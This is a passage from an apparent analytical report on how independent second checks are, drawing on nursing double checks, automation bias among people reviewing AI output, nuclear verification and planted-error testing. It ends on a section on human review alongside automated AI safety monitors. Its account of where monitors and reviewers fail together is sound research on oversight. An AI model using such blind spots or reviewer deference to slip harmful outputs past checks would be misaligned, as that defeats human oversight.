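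The checker can also influence the first person. In some of Douglass and colleagues' simulations, the first nurse voiced a concern and the second gave false reassurance or hurried the first along. In such cases, the second check removes a correct doubt. THERP's equations can't represent this because they assume that the first task is finished before the second person begins.

Shared responsibility has the strongest experimental support. In the trial by Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, nurses with less than five years' experience detected 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first checker in a pair. Since they missed 27% alone, they must have missed roughly 42% as first checkers, or about 1.6 times as many. Psychologists call this social loafing, meaning that people make less effort in a group than alone.

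Swain and Guttmann dismissed this concern for nuclear plants because the loss of care would have to be about tenfold to cancel out a good check. But a 1.6-fold increase is enough if the second person misses nearly two-thirds of the remaining errors, and second checkers in several of these studies missed about that share. The comparison is inexact because Swain and Guttmann were thinking of people who make errors, whereas these nurses were looking for errors someone else had planted.

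Schwappach and colleagues surveyed 274 cancer nurses at three Swiss hospitals. About 30% agreed that some colleagues relied too much on the second person, but only 15% said they sometimes did so themselves. About 95% found it reassuring that a co-worker would check the dangerous drugs they prepared. Although 28% said double checks were often a superficial routine, 94% were convinced of the benefits of double checking as their own unit did it. The survey measured nurses' opinions of checking, not how well it works, but the results help explain why the practice continues despite such weak evidence.

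Some errors are hard for any checker to detect, however independent. ECRI's *Independent double checks*, a summary of research on medication safety, lists studies in which second checkers detected from 15% to 95% of errors. In the study with the lowest figure, nurses using a checklist detected only 15% of wrong-patient errors, but they detected 80% when prompted to verify the patient's identity. Adding another nurse with the original checklist would probably not have helped much, because that nurse would have had the same incomplete instructions.

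Shared training can have a similar effect. In the Lausanne simulation, 75% of the physician pairs noticed the allergy, compared with 47% of the pairs of nurses and assistants. But 46% of the physician pairs noticed the expired bottle, compared with 69% of the other pairs. Two people from the same profession may therefore tend to overlook the same things, although Hannou and colleagues did not test mixed pairs of physicians and nurses.

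Differences in difficulty could even explain all of the excess joint failures in the 2026 trial. Suppose half of the planted errors are easy and a nurse misses each of them 1 time in 100, while the other half are hard and a nurse misses each of them 2 times in 3. One nurse would miss about 34% of all the errors. If two nurses never communicate and both try as hard as they would alone, about 22% of the errors would get past both of them. These rates almost exactly match the trial's results for single and double checks.

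The trial's measurements of first checkers suggest that reduced effort also contributed. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to publish each nurse's result for each planted error, so that others could see whether most pairs missed the same few errors.

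## Do reviewers defer to automated systems?

People who review a machine's work usually make more mistakes when the machine is wrong than they would have made without it. Researchers call the cause automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. The effect varies widely. In experiments where the dependence weight can be calculated, it ranges from zero for some experts to about two-thirds for people answering trivia questions.

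### Two kinds of error

A reviewer can follow a machine's wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission, or miss a problem that the machine didn't flag, which they call an error of omission. (THERP uses the same terms for doing an action wrongly and leaving one out.) In the earlier valve example, the checker would make an error of commission by believing a control room indicator that wrongly showed the valve was open. If the valve also had an alarm that should sound whenever it was left shut, not looking at the valve because the alarm was silent would be an error of omission.

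In a 1999 aviation study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a very reliable computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. When the computer failed to announce an event, people who had it were more likely to miss the event than people without it. Some also followed its wrong recommendations even though other instruments, which were always right, contradicted them.

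*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes an early description of deference to machines, in which people use a machine's decision "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It also cites studies in which operators caught a machine's errors, and others in which people trusted a machine too little and overrode it when it was right. So the useful question is how much a particular reviewer defers on a particular task.

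### From accuracy to a dependence weight

Knowing how often people follow wrong advice isn't enough to estimate dependence, because some of them would have made the same mistake alone. An analyst needs the reviewer's accuracy on comparable cases under two conditions, working alone and working with a machine that is wrong. THERP's formula then rearranges to

d = 1 − (accuracy when the machine is wrong) / (accuracy alone).

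In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

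People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. The weight is therefore 1 − 31.5/45.8, or 0.31, about twice THERP's value for moderate dependence.

Participants consulted the chatbot on about 53% of the problems where it was wrong and followed its advice in 80% of those consultations, so they gave its wrong answer on roughly 42% of those problems. The weight is lower than 0.42, which suggests that the people who gave the chatbot's answer were more likely than others to have failed alone. Participants followed correct advice more often, 93% of the time, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. But access to the chatbot raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half its answers were wrong.

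Professionals show a similar effect in their own work. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from Britain's National Health Service breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to examine 60 mammograms, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. The mammograms included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers found a median of 71% of these cancers alone and 39% with the AI. The weight is 1 − 39/71, or 0.45, close to THERP's value for high dependence.

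The AI's false alarms did not make the same readers less accurate. On 14 cases where it wrongly marked something as suspicious, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. The marks carried scores, and low scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI's three marks had scores of 10 to 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did so with the AI.

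The readers may also have become more reluctant to call anyone back in the second session. That would raise the share of healthy women they cleared and lower the share of cancers they found, so some of the 0.45 might not come from trusting the AI when it flagged nothing. Eye-tracking slightly supports the automation-bias explanation. On the missed cancers, readers fixated on points in the image slightly less often with the AI (0.44 times per second) than without it (0.47).

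False alarms did mislead less experienced readers in another experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in an artery), with and without AI. The table gives their results for scans with a false alarm, where "correct" means rating the scan as unremarkable, alongside those from the other two experiments.

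| Reviewers and task | Correct alone | Correct when the AI was wrong | Dependence weight (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab volunteers, reasoning problems | 45.8% | 31.5% | 0.31 |
| Mammogram readers, cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% | 0.45 |
| Inexperienced readers, false aneurysm alarms | 63.3% | 23.3% | 0.63 |
| Moderately experienced readers, same task | 60.0% | 46.7% | 0.22 |
| Very experienced readers, same task | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0 |

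Each aneurysm row is based on only 30 ratings. A reader who expressed slight suspicion also counts as wrong in these rows, so the 0.63 overstates how many readers would have reported an aneurysm.

These weights leave out part of the dependence. They come from comparing people on the same cases with and without the machine, so they measure the direct influence of its output but not the common cause, that some cases are hard for people and machines alike. Suppose mammogram readers working alone miss 20% of all cancers but 29% of those the AI also misses. An analyst who starts from the 20% needs a weight of (0.61 − 0.20)/0.80, or 0.51, to reach the 61% that readers missed with the AI.

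The weights also may not hold for easier work. By THERP's formula with a weight of 0.45, a reviewer who misses 1 error in 100 when working alone would miss 46% of those the machine got wrong. Easterling's alternative, described earlier, multiplies the odds of failure. The mammogram readers' odds of missing a cancer were about 3.8 times as high with the AI, and the same factor would raise a miss rate of 1% to only about 4%. The experiments used difficult cases, so they can't show which prediction is more accurate for a reviewer who rarely errs.

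### Wrong advice from language models

Physicians can still be misled by a language model's mistakes after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

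The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the group with error-free advice and 76.1% of the time in the group that got bad advice on three of its six cases. If the second group was also right 90.5% of the time on the three cases with good advice, its accuracy on the other three was 2 × 76.1 − 90.5, or about 62%.

The trial had no comparison group without access to the recommendations, so it gives only an upper limit for the weight. If correct advice doesn't make physicians less accurate, their accuracy without it would have been at most 90.5%, and the weight at most 1 − 61.7/90.5, or 0.32. The trial's adjusted difference between the groups is larger and would put the limit at about 0.40. If physicians alone would have got 75% right, the weight would be only 0.18. The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

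People deferred more when they had no easy way to check. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment by Valerio Capraro and two colleagues, who asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose a language model that usually got these questions wrong. Accuracy was 27% without AI and 9% with it, which implies a weight of about 0.67. The true weight may be slightly higher, because the model was sometimes right.

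The share of people who said they didn't know fell from 44% to 3%. If both sets of figures are shares of all answers, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%. For a safety reviewer, becoming less willing to say "I don't know" could matter as much as becoming less accurate, since an unsure reviewer may ask someone else to look.

Some trials have found that people defer too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 50 American physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians might have done better by deferring to it more. If we treat the score with GPT-4 as a weighted average of the physicians' unaided score and the model's, the model's weight was about 0.11 (2 of the 18 points between them). The confidence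 interval allows a weight anywhere from zero to about 0.44.

*Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* cites a randomised trial in which medical students gave less weight to feedback attributed to ChatGPT than people typically give to advice. Warnings that the system could be wrong barely changed their diagnoses, perhaps because the students already distrusted it.

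People defer to other people as well as to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. This fits the evidence on nurses who defer to colleagues, and suggests that replacing a human first check with an automated one would not by itself make the second check more independent.

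### Why a better team result doesn't show independence

The best evidence in favour of human review with AI comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms by risk, so most went to one radiologist instead of two. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026. According to Sánchez's summary, screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, and the AI group had no more false alarms than the standard group. An earlier analysis found that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

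This study is much larger than any of the experiments with wrong advice, and it measured outcomes in real patients. Cancers that appeared between screenings, after an all-clear, were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 in the comparison group). If automation bias was present, its harm did not outweigh the benefits of the AI.

But a team can improve overall even if its members tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose the AI flags 70 of every 100 cancers and misses 30. These figures are invented because the trial's published results don't separate the two groups. The table shows two ways radiologists could then reach the trial's 80.5%.

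| | Radiologists who defer | Radiologists who judge independently |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found among the 70 flagged | 70 | 58.4 |
| Cancers found among the 30 not flagged | 10.5 | 22.1 |
| Total found | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Dependence weight for the AI's misses | 0.53 | 0 |

In the first column, the radiologists accept every correct flag but find only 35% of the cancers the AI missed, compared with the 73.8% of cancers that pairs of radiologists find without the AI. In the second, they find 73.8% of the cancers the AI missed but overlook or overrule a sixth of its correct flags. Both accounts match the 19.5 of 100 cancers that were actually missed, so the outcome for patients is the same. An analyst who multiplied the AI's miss rate by the radiologists' would expect only about 8 to be missed.

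To tell these cases apart, the researchers would need to report how many of the cancers that the AI rated as low risk were still found by radiologists. The difference matters little for deciding whether to use this AI in screening, but a great deal for predicting what would happen if the software deteriorated, because radiologists who defer to it would miss many of the extra cancers it no longer flagged.

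People and machines can also miss the same cases without any deference. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test in which Google's system read 115,973 old mammograms independently of the original human readers. The system found 54.1% of all cancers diagnosed over 39 months, but only 25.0% of those diagnosed between screenings, after the human readers had given the all-clear. Its miss rate was 75% for these cancers and 46% overall, which gives a coincident-failure ratio of about 1.6. Some of the cancers were probably invisible or absent when the mammogram was taken, so no reader could have found them. Keeping the human and machine verdicts separate would not remove this part of the dependence.

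### What makes deference stronger or weaker

Experience usually reduces deference. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion | Upper limit for d |
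|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.75 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.69 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.45 |

The last column is an upper limit for the same reason as in the Pakistani trial. The very experienced radiologists were less swayed by wrong suggestions, but still got fewer than half of those cases right.

Something other than better unaided performance may protect experts. In the aneurysm study, all three groups were about equally accurate alone, yet their weights ranged from 0.63 to zero. With only three readers in each group, one unusually trusting or sceptical person could explain much of this difference. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees on malignant cases, while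 advanced trainees, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, stayed about as accurate as before. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, cites work on chest X-rays in which experts also followed wrong advice, even when researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

Time pressure had little effect on deference in a second experiment by Shaw and Nave, which gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. Those who consulted the chatbot under this limit followed its wrong answers 72% of the time, compared with 75% for people with no limit. Time pressure mainly made participants less accurate, with or without AI. Because this was a short test with a countdown, it provides little evidence about a reviewer who is several hours into a shift.

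In a third experiment, one group earned a bonus for each correct answer and learned after each problem whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. The improvement may not have come from reduced dependence, because the bonuses and feedback also made people more accurate on a problem they solved alone.

| Condition | Correct alone | Correct when the chatbot was wrong | Dependence weight (d) |
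|---|---|---|---|
| No incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 0.28 |
| Incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 0.29 |

By this measure, motivated participants made fewer mistakes, but bad advice reduced their correct answers by the same proportion. Someone who looked only at the rejection rate would have concluded that dependence had fallen sharply.

Rare errors are probably harder to catch than the frequent ones in these experiments. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the mammography suggestions 12 times in 40, whereas a useful system in everyday work errs far less often. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher on visual search quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. In North American breast screening, about 0.4% of women have the disease. Even if software removed half the exams without missing a cancer, the rate among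 the rest would rise only to 0.8%. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct outputs in a row also has good reason to trust the next one. None of these experiments tested reviewers in such conditions, so their weights could be too low for routine work.

Automated flags also change where reviewers look. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists with AI spent more time on the areas it marked and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the marks are right, but leaves less attention for anything the AI missed. Lowering the AI's threshold so that it marks more areas can slow reading. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

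Explanations can help if the reviewer can quickly compare them with the evidence. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and a heatmap of the areas that most influenced its advice. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. Radiologists who saw the advice first followed the altered recommendations 36% of the time without heatmaps and 18% with them. Forming an opinion before seeing the advice made little difference to the rate without heatmaps.

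The heatmaps may account for only part of the benefit, because the radiologists always used them last, on their third look at each case. A written explanation may be less useful than a heatmap, since checking an argument can take as much thought as solving the problem. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave an explanation with every wrong answer, and people still followed most of those answers. Sánchez suggests that this difference in how hard the output is to check could explain why AI has helped clinicians more with finding abnormalities in images than with making complex diagnoses, but no trial has tested the idea directly.

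### Reviewing an agent's work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, writing code and running it, and may ask a person for approval along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this makes review much harder, because the reviewer has to follow a long, fast-moving record of plans, tool use and results while also pursuing their own goal. After many routine requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a problem known as approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

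Repeated approvals by the same reviewer may not be independent checks. Suppose an agent misunderstands a task and asks for approval ten times. If the reviewer had an independent 1 in 10 chance of missing the mistake each time, it would get past all ten approvals only once in 10 billion such tasks. But a reviewer who accepts the mistaken plan at the start will probably think each later step looks right, because it matches the plan. The chance of missing the mistake all ten times may then be close to the chance of missing it in the plan. Mitchell and colleagues' paper is an argument based on earlier research and doesn't measure how often reviewers of agents miss errors, so it can't be used to calculate a dependence weight.

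Long use of automation may also weaken the skills that a reviewer needs. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who looked for precancerous growths in the bowel. In procedures without AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% during the three months afterwards. This is early evidence that using AI weakened their skills, but it isn't proof, because the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods.

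If such a loss is real, the dependence weight alone would not show it. Suppose the mammogram readers' sensitivity without the AI fell from 71% to 60%, while their sensitivity with the AI stayed at 39% on the cancers it missed. The weight would fall from 0.45 to 0.35, as though the readers had become more independent, even though they would be finding no more of the cancers the AI missed.

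## What makes a second check more independent, and how can independence be measured?

US nuclear regulators began requiring independent verification after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where valves in the auxiliary feedwater system were in the wrong position. Similar errors continued, and the NRC's *Information Notice No. 84-51* (1984) lists several. At Turkey Point in Florida, one of three feedwater pumps was already out for maintenance when an operator hung tags on the wrong steam lines. Closing the valves on those lines disabled the other two pumps while a reactor was running at full power. Five days later the same operator realised the mistake and reported it.

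The NRC wanted two qualified people to verify such work, each working independently and signing for it. Some in the industry objected that this took too long and showed a lack of confidence in operators. The NRC called the objection shortsighted, because even the best operators occasionally make errors.

### Four kinds of check

A 2009 US Department of Energy handbook, quoted by Watson and Sides, distinguishes four kinds of check. The last column of the table is based on the earlier distinction between direct influence and common causes.

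| Kind of check | How it works | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Self-checking | The worker thinks through the action, then verifies the result | The worker's own misunderstandings, plus all common causes |
| Peer checking | A colleague beside the worker agrees with them on the action before and during it | Each can persuade the other, and both use the same labels and instructions |
| Concurrent verification | Two people at the same place and time separately confirm the equipment's condition before, during and after the action | The checker still sees what the worker does, and both use the same labels and instructions |
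| Independent verification | Another person confirms the condition later, away from the original action | Shared labels, instructions and training, and trust in whoever did the job |

A less independent check is sometimes the better choice. A colleague standing beside the worker can stop a mistake before it happens, while a later verifier can only find it afterward, when it may be too late to correct. The Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) gives the example of temporary electrical connections, where a single mistake could shut down critical equipment. Both people should identify the connection separately, then agree on what to do.

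Some work also leaves nothing for a later verifier to inspect. Operators often set a partly open valve by closing it and counting the turns as they reopen it. A verifier who repeated this would undo the setting they were meant to check.

The Department of Energy's *Conduct of Operations* (2026), an order approved in August, retains both independent and concurrent verification. Nuclear sites must specify which equipment and situations need independent verification, and when, if ever, concurrent verification is acceptable. The order defines independent verification only as a check by "a separate qualified person". It doesn't mention separating the two checks in time or distance, or hiding the first answer from the second checker, so the check's independence depends on each site's procedures.

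Watson and Sides found no evidence on how well these kinds of check work in practice. Ranking one kind above another is based on reasoning about what influences the checker and on experiments from other fields.

### Separation in time and place

A verifier who watches an operator read the procedure, check the label, turn the valve and tick off the item will naturally assume the operator did it correctly. The Department of Energy therefore recommends that the verifier stay away during the work, come later and go through the procedure personally. The rail-control experiment described earlier supports keeping the two people apart, but it did not separate the effect of distance from that of hiding the first answer. The main drawback is delay, during which any error remains in place. Some checks also expose a second person to radiation.

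Separating two checks does little to remove the causes of error they share. In the earlier example of misleading valve labels, a checker who arrives a day later still has an even chance of inspecting the wrong valve. When workers tag equipment to keep others from operating it, the Department of Energy tells the verifier to identify each component from the same procedures, drawings and labels that the worker used. The verifier can then catch a mistake in reading a drawing, but not a mistake in the drawing itself. Watson and Sides recommend using different sources of information instead.

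Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, argue that neither a long time gap nor a different crew guarantees independence, because people in one organisation can share a mindset. In their view, dependence ends when someone receives information good enough to change their understanding of the situation, and information that the person explains away has no effect. They base this on psychological theory rather than data.

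They also distinguish a slip by someone who understands the situation from a mistake caused by misunderstanding it. Only the misunderstanding makes a later error more likely. By the same reasoning, a worker who forgot to reopen a valve is less likely to mislead the checker than one who is convinced it should be shut and tells the checker so.

### A different method or source of data

Using different evidence can remove a common cause of error that separation leaves in place. For a manual valve, the Department of Energy prefers a physical test: the verifier tries to turn the valve slightly further closed, and it moves only if it is open. Where possible, the verifier should also check another indication, such as flow or pressure. Indicator lights in the control room are less reliable, and some faulty ones have gone unnoticed for a long time.

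A full-flow test can be better still, because water coming through the pipe shows that the valve is open, regardless of its label. The test would therefore catch the error that misleads both people in the label example. But it covers only the equipment it exercises. Running a pump in a loop, for instance, does not show that the valves on the main route are open. At Oyster Creek in New Jersey, workers assembled a valve incorrectly, and the plant's periodic tests did not reveal the mistake for more than 21 months.

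A repeated calculation can also share an error with the first. In two incidents, reactor operators began a startup before anyone noticed an error in the predicted position of the control rods. The Department of Energy then required two independent calculations of that position. If a computer program does the arithmetic, two people must determine the inputs separately, but a fault in the program would still affect both results.

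The best measurements of this kind come from software. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that 27 programs written separately from one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an analysis of AI in software security, describes a repeat of the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study, a vote among programs from five models achieved less than half the improvement that independence would have allowed. Using different authors helped, but many of the shared failures in the repeat experiment came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the shared specification.

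### Withholding the first answer

Separation works partly by keeping the checker from learning the first answer, but an organisation can also withhold that answer when two people work side by side. Nakata, in *Improving Human Reliability On Checking*, describes a routine from steam railways. A station officer gave the driver's assistant a token that permitted the train to enter a section of track and had a hole of a particular shape. The assistant asked the driver what shape the hole should be, and the driver answered from the timetable without seeing the token, so neither could simply agree with the other.

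Nakata also recommends asking checkers for details they can't guess. When nearly every answer on a checklist is yes, people start ticking yes without looking. A form might instead ask for the reading from a valve's position indicator. This takes longer, and Nakata gives no error rates showing how much it helps.

In double data entry, people type the same data twice and a machine compares the results. Nakata cites a 1969 study in which 10% to 15% of errors survived this process. If a second typist would rarely make the same error by chance, that survival rate implies a dependence weight of roughly 0.10 to 0.15, close to THERP's moderate level. Both typists may have misread the same handwriting.

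Another option is to show the checker the first answer only after they have recorded their own. Ghanem cites experiments by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of design reduced over-reliance on a machine. But in the mammography study with altered AI recommendations, forming an opinion first made little difference when radiologists had no heatmaps. Ghanem treats the effect on joint failures as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

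A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the machine's verdict has to review every case in full, which may use up much of the time that automation was meant to save. But the organisation gets a record of what the reviewer would have missed alone and how often they changed their mind after seeing the verdict. The organisation also needs a rule for disagreements. The Department of Energy tells a verifier who finds a discrepancy to stop and call a supervisor rather than correct it, because the verifier may be wrong.

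### Different training and rank

People with different training may overlook different things, as the physicians and nurses did in the Lausanne simulation. A checker from another field may also miss more errors overall, but lower dependence can make up for this. Suppose an expert colleague would miss 10% of errors when checking independently but is highly dependent on the first person, while an outsider would miss 30% independently and has low dependence. By THERP's equations, the colleague misses 55% of the errors that reach them and the outsider misses about 34%. These results rely on assumed levels of dependence, which none of the hospital studies described earlier measured for pairs with different training.

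Giving a junior checker a separate manager may reduce the deference to rank described earlier, but it does not give them different knowledge. Similarly, Ghanem points out that two organisations can be separate in management, finance and technical staff, as a common standard for software verification requires, and still use the same AI model with the same blind spots. Ghanem expects a person and an AI model to share fewer blind spots than two similar models do, but wants organisations to measure this for each pair.

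Planting errors in the material a reviewer checks might also keep the reviewer alert. Ghanem cites research by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey in which experts became less vigilant when automation was reliably right and recovered when its reliability varied. This makes the idea plausible but doesn't test it directly. Someone also has to track every planted error and remove it before it can do harm.

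### Why hard cases produce joint failures

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a model of why separately written programs fail together. Ghanem applies it to any pair in which one party produces or passes errors and another checks for them. For each case, let b be the probability that the first safeguard fails and t the probability that the checker then misses the error. If the two don't influence each other on a given case, the joint failure rate over all cases is

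average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

The covariance of b and t is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both parties, and zero if either party finds all cases equally hard.

In the label example, the two average rates multiply to 0.0001, but the joint failure rate is 1 in 400, or 0.0025. The difference of about 0.0024 is the covariance, and it comes from the badly labelled valve.

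The covariance can also be negative. Suppose the first safeguard fails on 19% of one kind of case and 1% of another, equally common kind, while the checker fails on 1% of the first kind and 19% of the second. Each fails on 10% of cases overall, but both fail on only 0.19% of cases, compared with the 1% expected under independence. An organisation could aim for this by choosing a checker who is good at the kinds of case on which the first safeguard fails most often.

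This model describes common causes but does not cover a checker who copies the first answer, because then the two influence each other on the same case. The coincident-failure ratio, used earlier for pairs of nurses, includes both effects. It equals the checker's miss rate on errors that got past the first safeguard, divided by the checker's miss rate on errors chosen independently of that safeguard.

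### Linking the ratio to THERP

Dividing THERP's conditional HEP, d + (1 − d)k, by the basic HEP, k, gives

coincident-failure ratio = (1 − d) + d/k.

| Dependence level | Ratio if k = 0.01 | Ratio if k = 0.1 | Ratio if k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low | 6.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Moderate | 15 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| High | 50.5 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Complete | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

The same ratio can therefore indicate very different levels of dependence. A ratio of about 2 indicates high dependence for a checker who misses 30% of errors alone, but less than low dependence for one who misses 1%. The ratio cannot exceed 1/k, so it is always fairly low for a weak checker. Analysts need to report k with the ratio and should be wary of applying a ratio from a difficult experiment to easy routine work.

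### How many planted errors a test needs

To measure how often the checker misses errors that the first safeguard missed, testers can plant errors ahead of both and count only those that get past the first. Suppose they want to show with 95% confidence that the checker misses fewer than 20% of such errors. If the true miss rate were 20%, the chance of catching n errors in a row would be 0.8 to the power n, which first falls below 5% at n = 14. The smallest test that could show this therefore needs 14 errors that got past the first safeguard, and the checker must catch all of them.

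If the first safeguard misses 1% of planted errors, the testers must plant about 1,400 errors to get those 14 cases, and many more to test a stricter claim.

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed, all caught | Planted errors if the first safeguard misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 500 |
| 20% | 14 | 1,400 |
| 10% | 29 | 2,900 |
| 5% | 59 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 |

These are minimum numbers, and a good checker could easily fail the test. A checker who misses 5% of such errors has a 49% chance of catching 14 in a row, and one who misses 10% has a 23% chance. If the testers allow one miss, they need 22 cases to support the same claim. They would need roughly 80 cases, or 8,000 planted errors, to give the checker who misses 10% an 80% chance of passing.

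A checker who passes with a conditional miss rate just under 20% may still not be independent. That rate is nearly twice the checker's miss rate when working alone if the latter is 10%, and nearly 20 times if it is 1%.

The calculation also assumes that each case is a separate test. Fourteen versions of one mistake shown to one reviewer provide little more evidence than a single case.

The better the first safeguard, the more errors testers must plant, because fewer get past it. Nurses checking alone missed about a third of the planted errors in the 2026 trial, so planting about 40 would be enough to get 14 past the first check. If the first safeguard is software, running 1,400 errors through it may be easy, and the human reviewer needs to see only the 14 or so that it misses. But testers should mix these with ordinary cases, because people watch more closely when errors are common. At one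 error per 100 items, the reviewer would have to examine about 1,400.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Planted errors can give a badly misleading result if they differ from the errors that reach the checker in real work. Suppose testers shut valves at random to see whether the checker notices. Only 1 in 100 of those valves has the misleading label, so the checker misses about 1% of the planted errors. But about half of the worker's real errors involve the misleading label, and the checker misses about 25% of all the worker's real errors. The random test correctly measures the checker's basic HEP, but an analyst who used that 1% as the conditional HEP would underestimate the risk 25-fold.

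Ghanem therefore proposes a test set that includes both errors made by the first party and errors planted independently of it. The coincident-failure ratio is the checker's miss rate on the first party's errors divided by the miss rate on the planted errors. The set also includes matched cases with no error, because otherwise a checker who rejected everything would look perfect. Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each type of error, because a checker may be independent of the first party on some types but not others.

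Using real errors from past records for the first group can make the checker's miss rate look too low, because the records omit errors that nobody found. Suppose 100 errors get past the first safeguard, the checker catches 60, and only 10 of the other 40 ever come to light. The records contain 70 errors, of which the checker missed 10, or 14%, but the true miss rate is 40%. An organisation can reduce this bias by having specialists re-examine a random sample of cases that both safeguards passed, although the specialists may miss some of the same errors.

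Reviewers may also try harder when they know they are being tested, as Swain and Guttmann suspected of the inspectors in the experiment described earlier. Planting errors unannounced in ordinary work reduces the problem until reviewers learn to recognize the planted errors. Ghanem advises keeping the test set confidential, changing it regularly and repeating the measurement whenever either party starts using a new or updated AI model.

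## How much credit can human review earn beside automated AI safeguards?

Companies that run AI systems often use an automated monitor, a program that flags outputs it classifies as harmful. Some also employ people to review outputs. To credit both safeguards, an analyst has to estimate how much the reviewer changes the chance that a harmful output gets through. With the same monitor and reviewer, the effect can range from a tenfold reduction to a roughly tenfold increase. It depends partly on how closely the reviewer's errors match the monitor's, but even more on which outputs the reviewer sees and which of the two decisions is final.

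### THERP's levels as an analogy

Suppose a monitor misses 1 harmful output in 100, and a reviewer working alone misses 1 in 10. The reviewer sees every output, and either can block it, so a harmful output gets through only if both miss it. THERP's equations give these results.

| Dependence level | Reviewer's miss rate on outputs the monitor missed | Joint miss rate | Reduction due to the reviewer |
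|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.10 | 0.001 | 10-fold |
| Low | 0.145 | 0.00145 | 6.9-fold |
| Moderate | 0.23 | 0.0023 | 4.4-fold |
| High | 0.55 | 0.0055 | 1.8-fold |
| Complete | 1 | 0.01 | None |

Swain and Guttmann chose these weights for tasks in nuclear plants, so applying them to people who read AI output that a second program has already checked is only an analogy. The table shows how much the assumed level of dependence matters, but an analyst can't use it to tell which row applies.

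### Which outputs the reviewer sees

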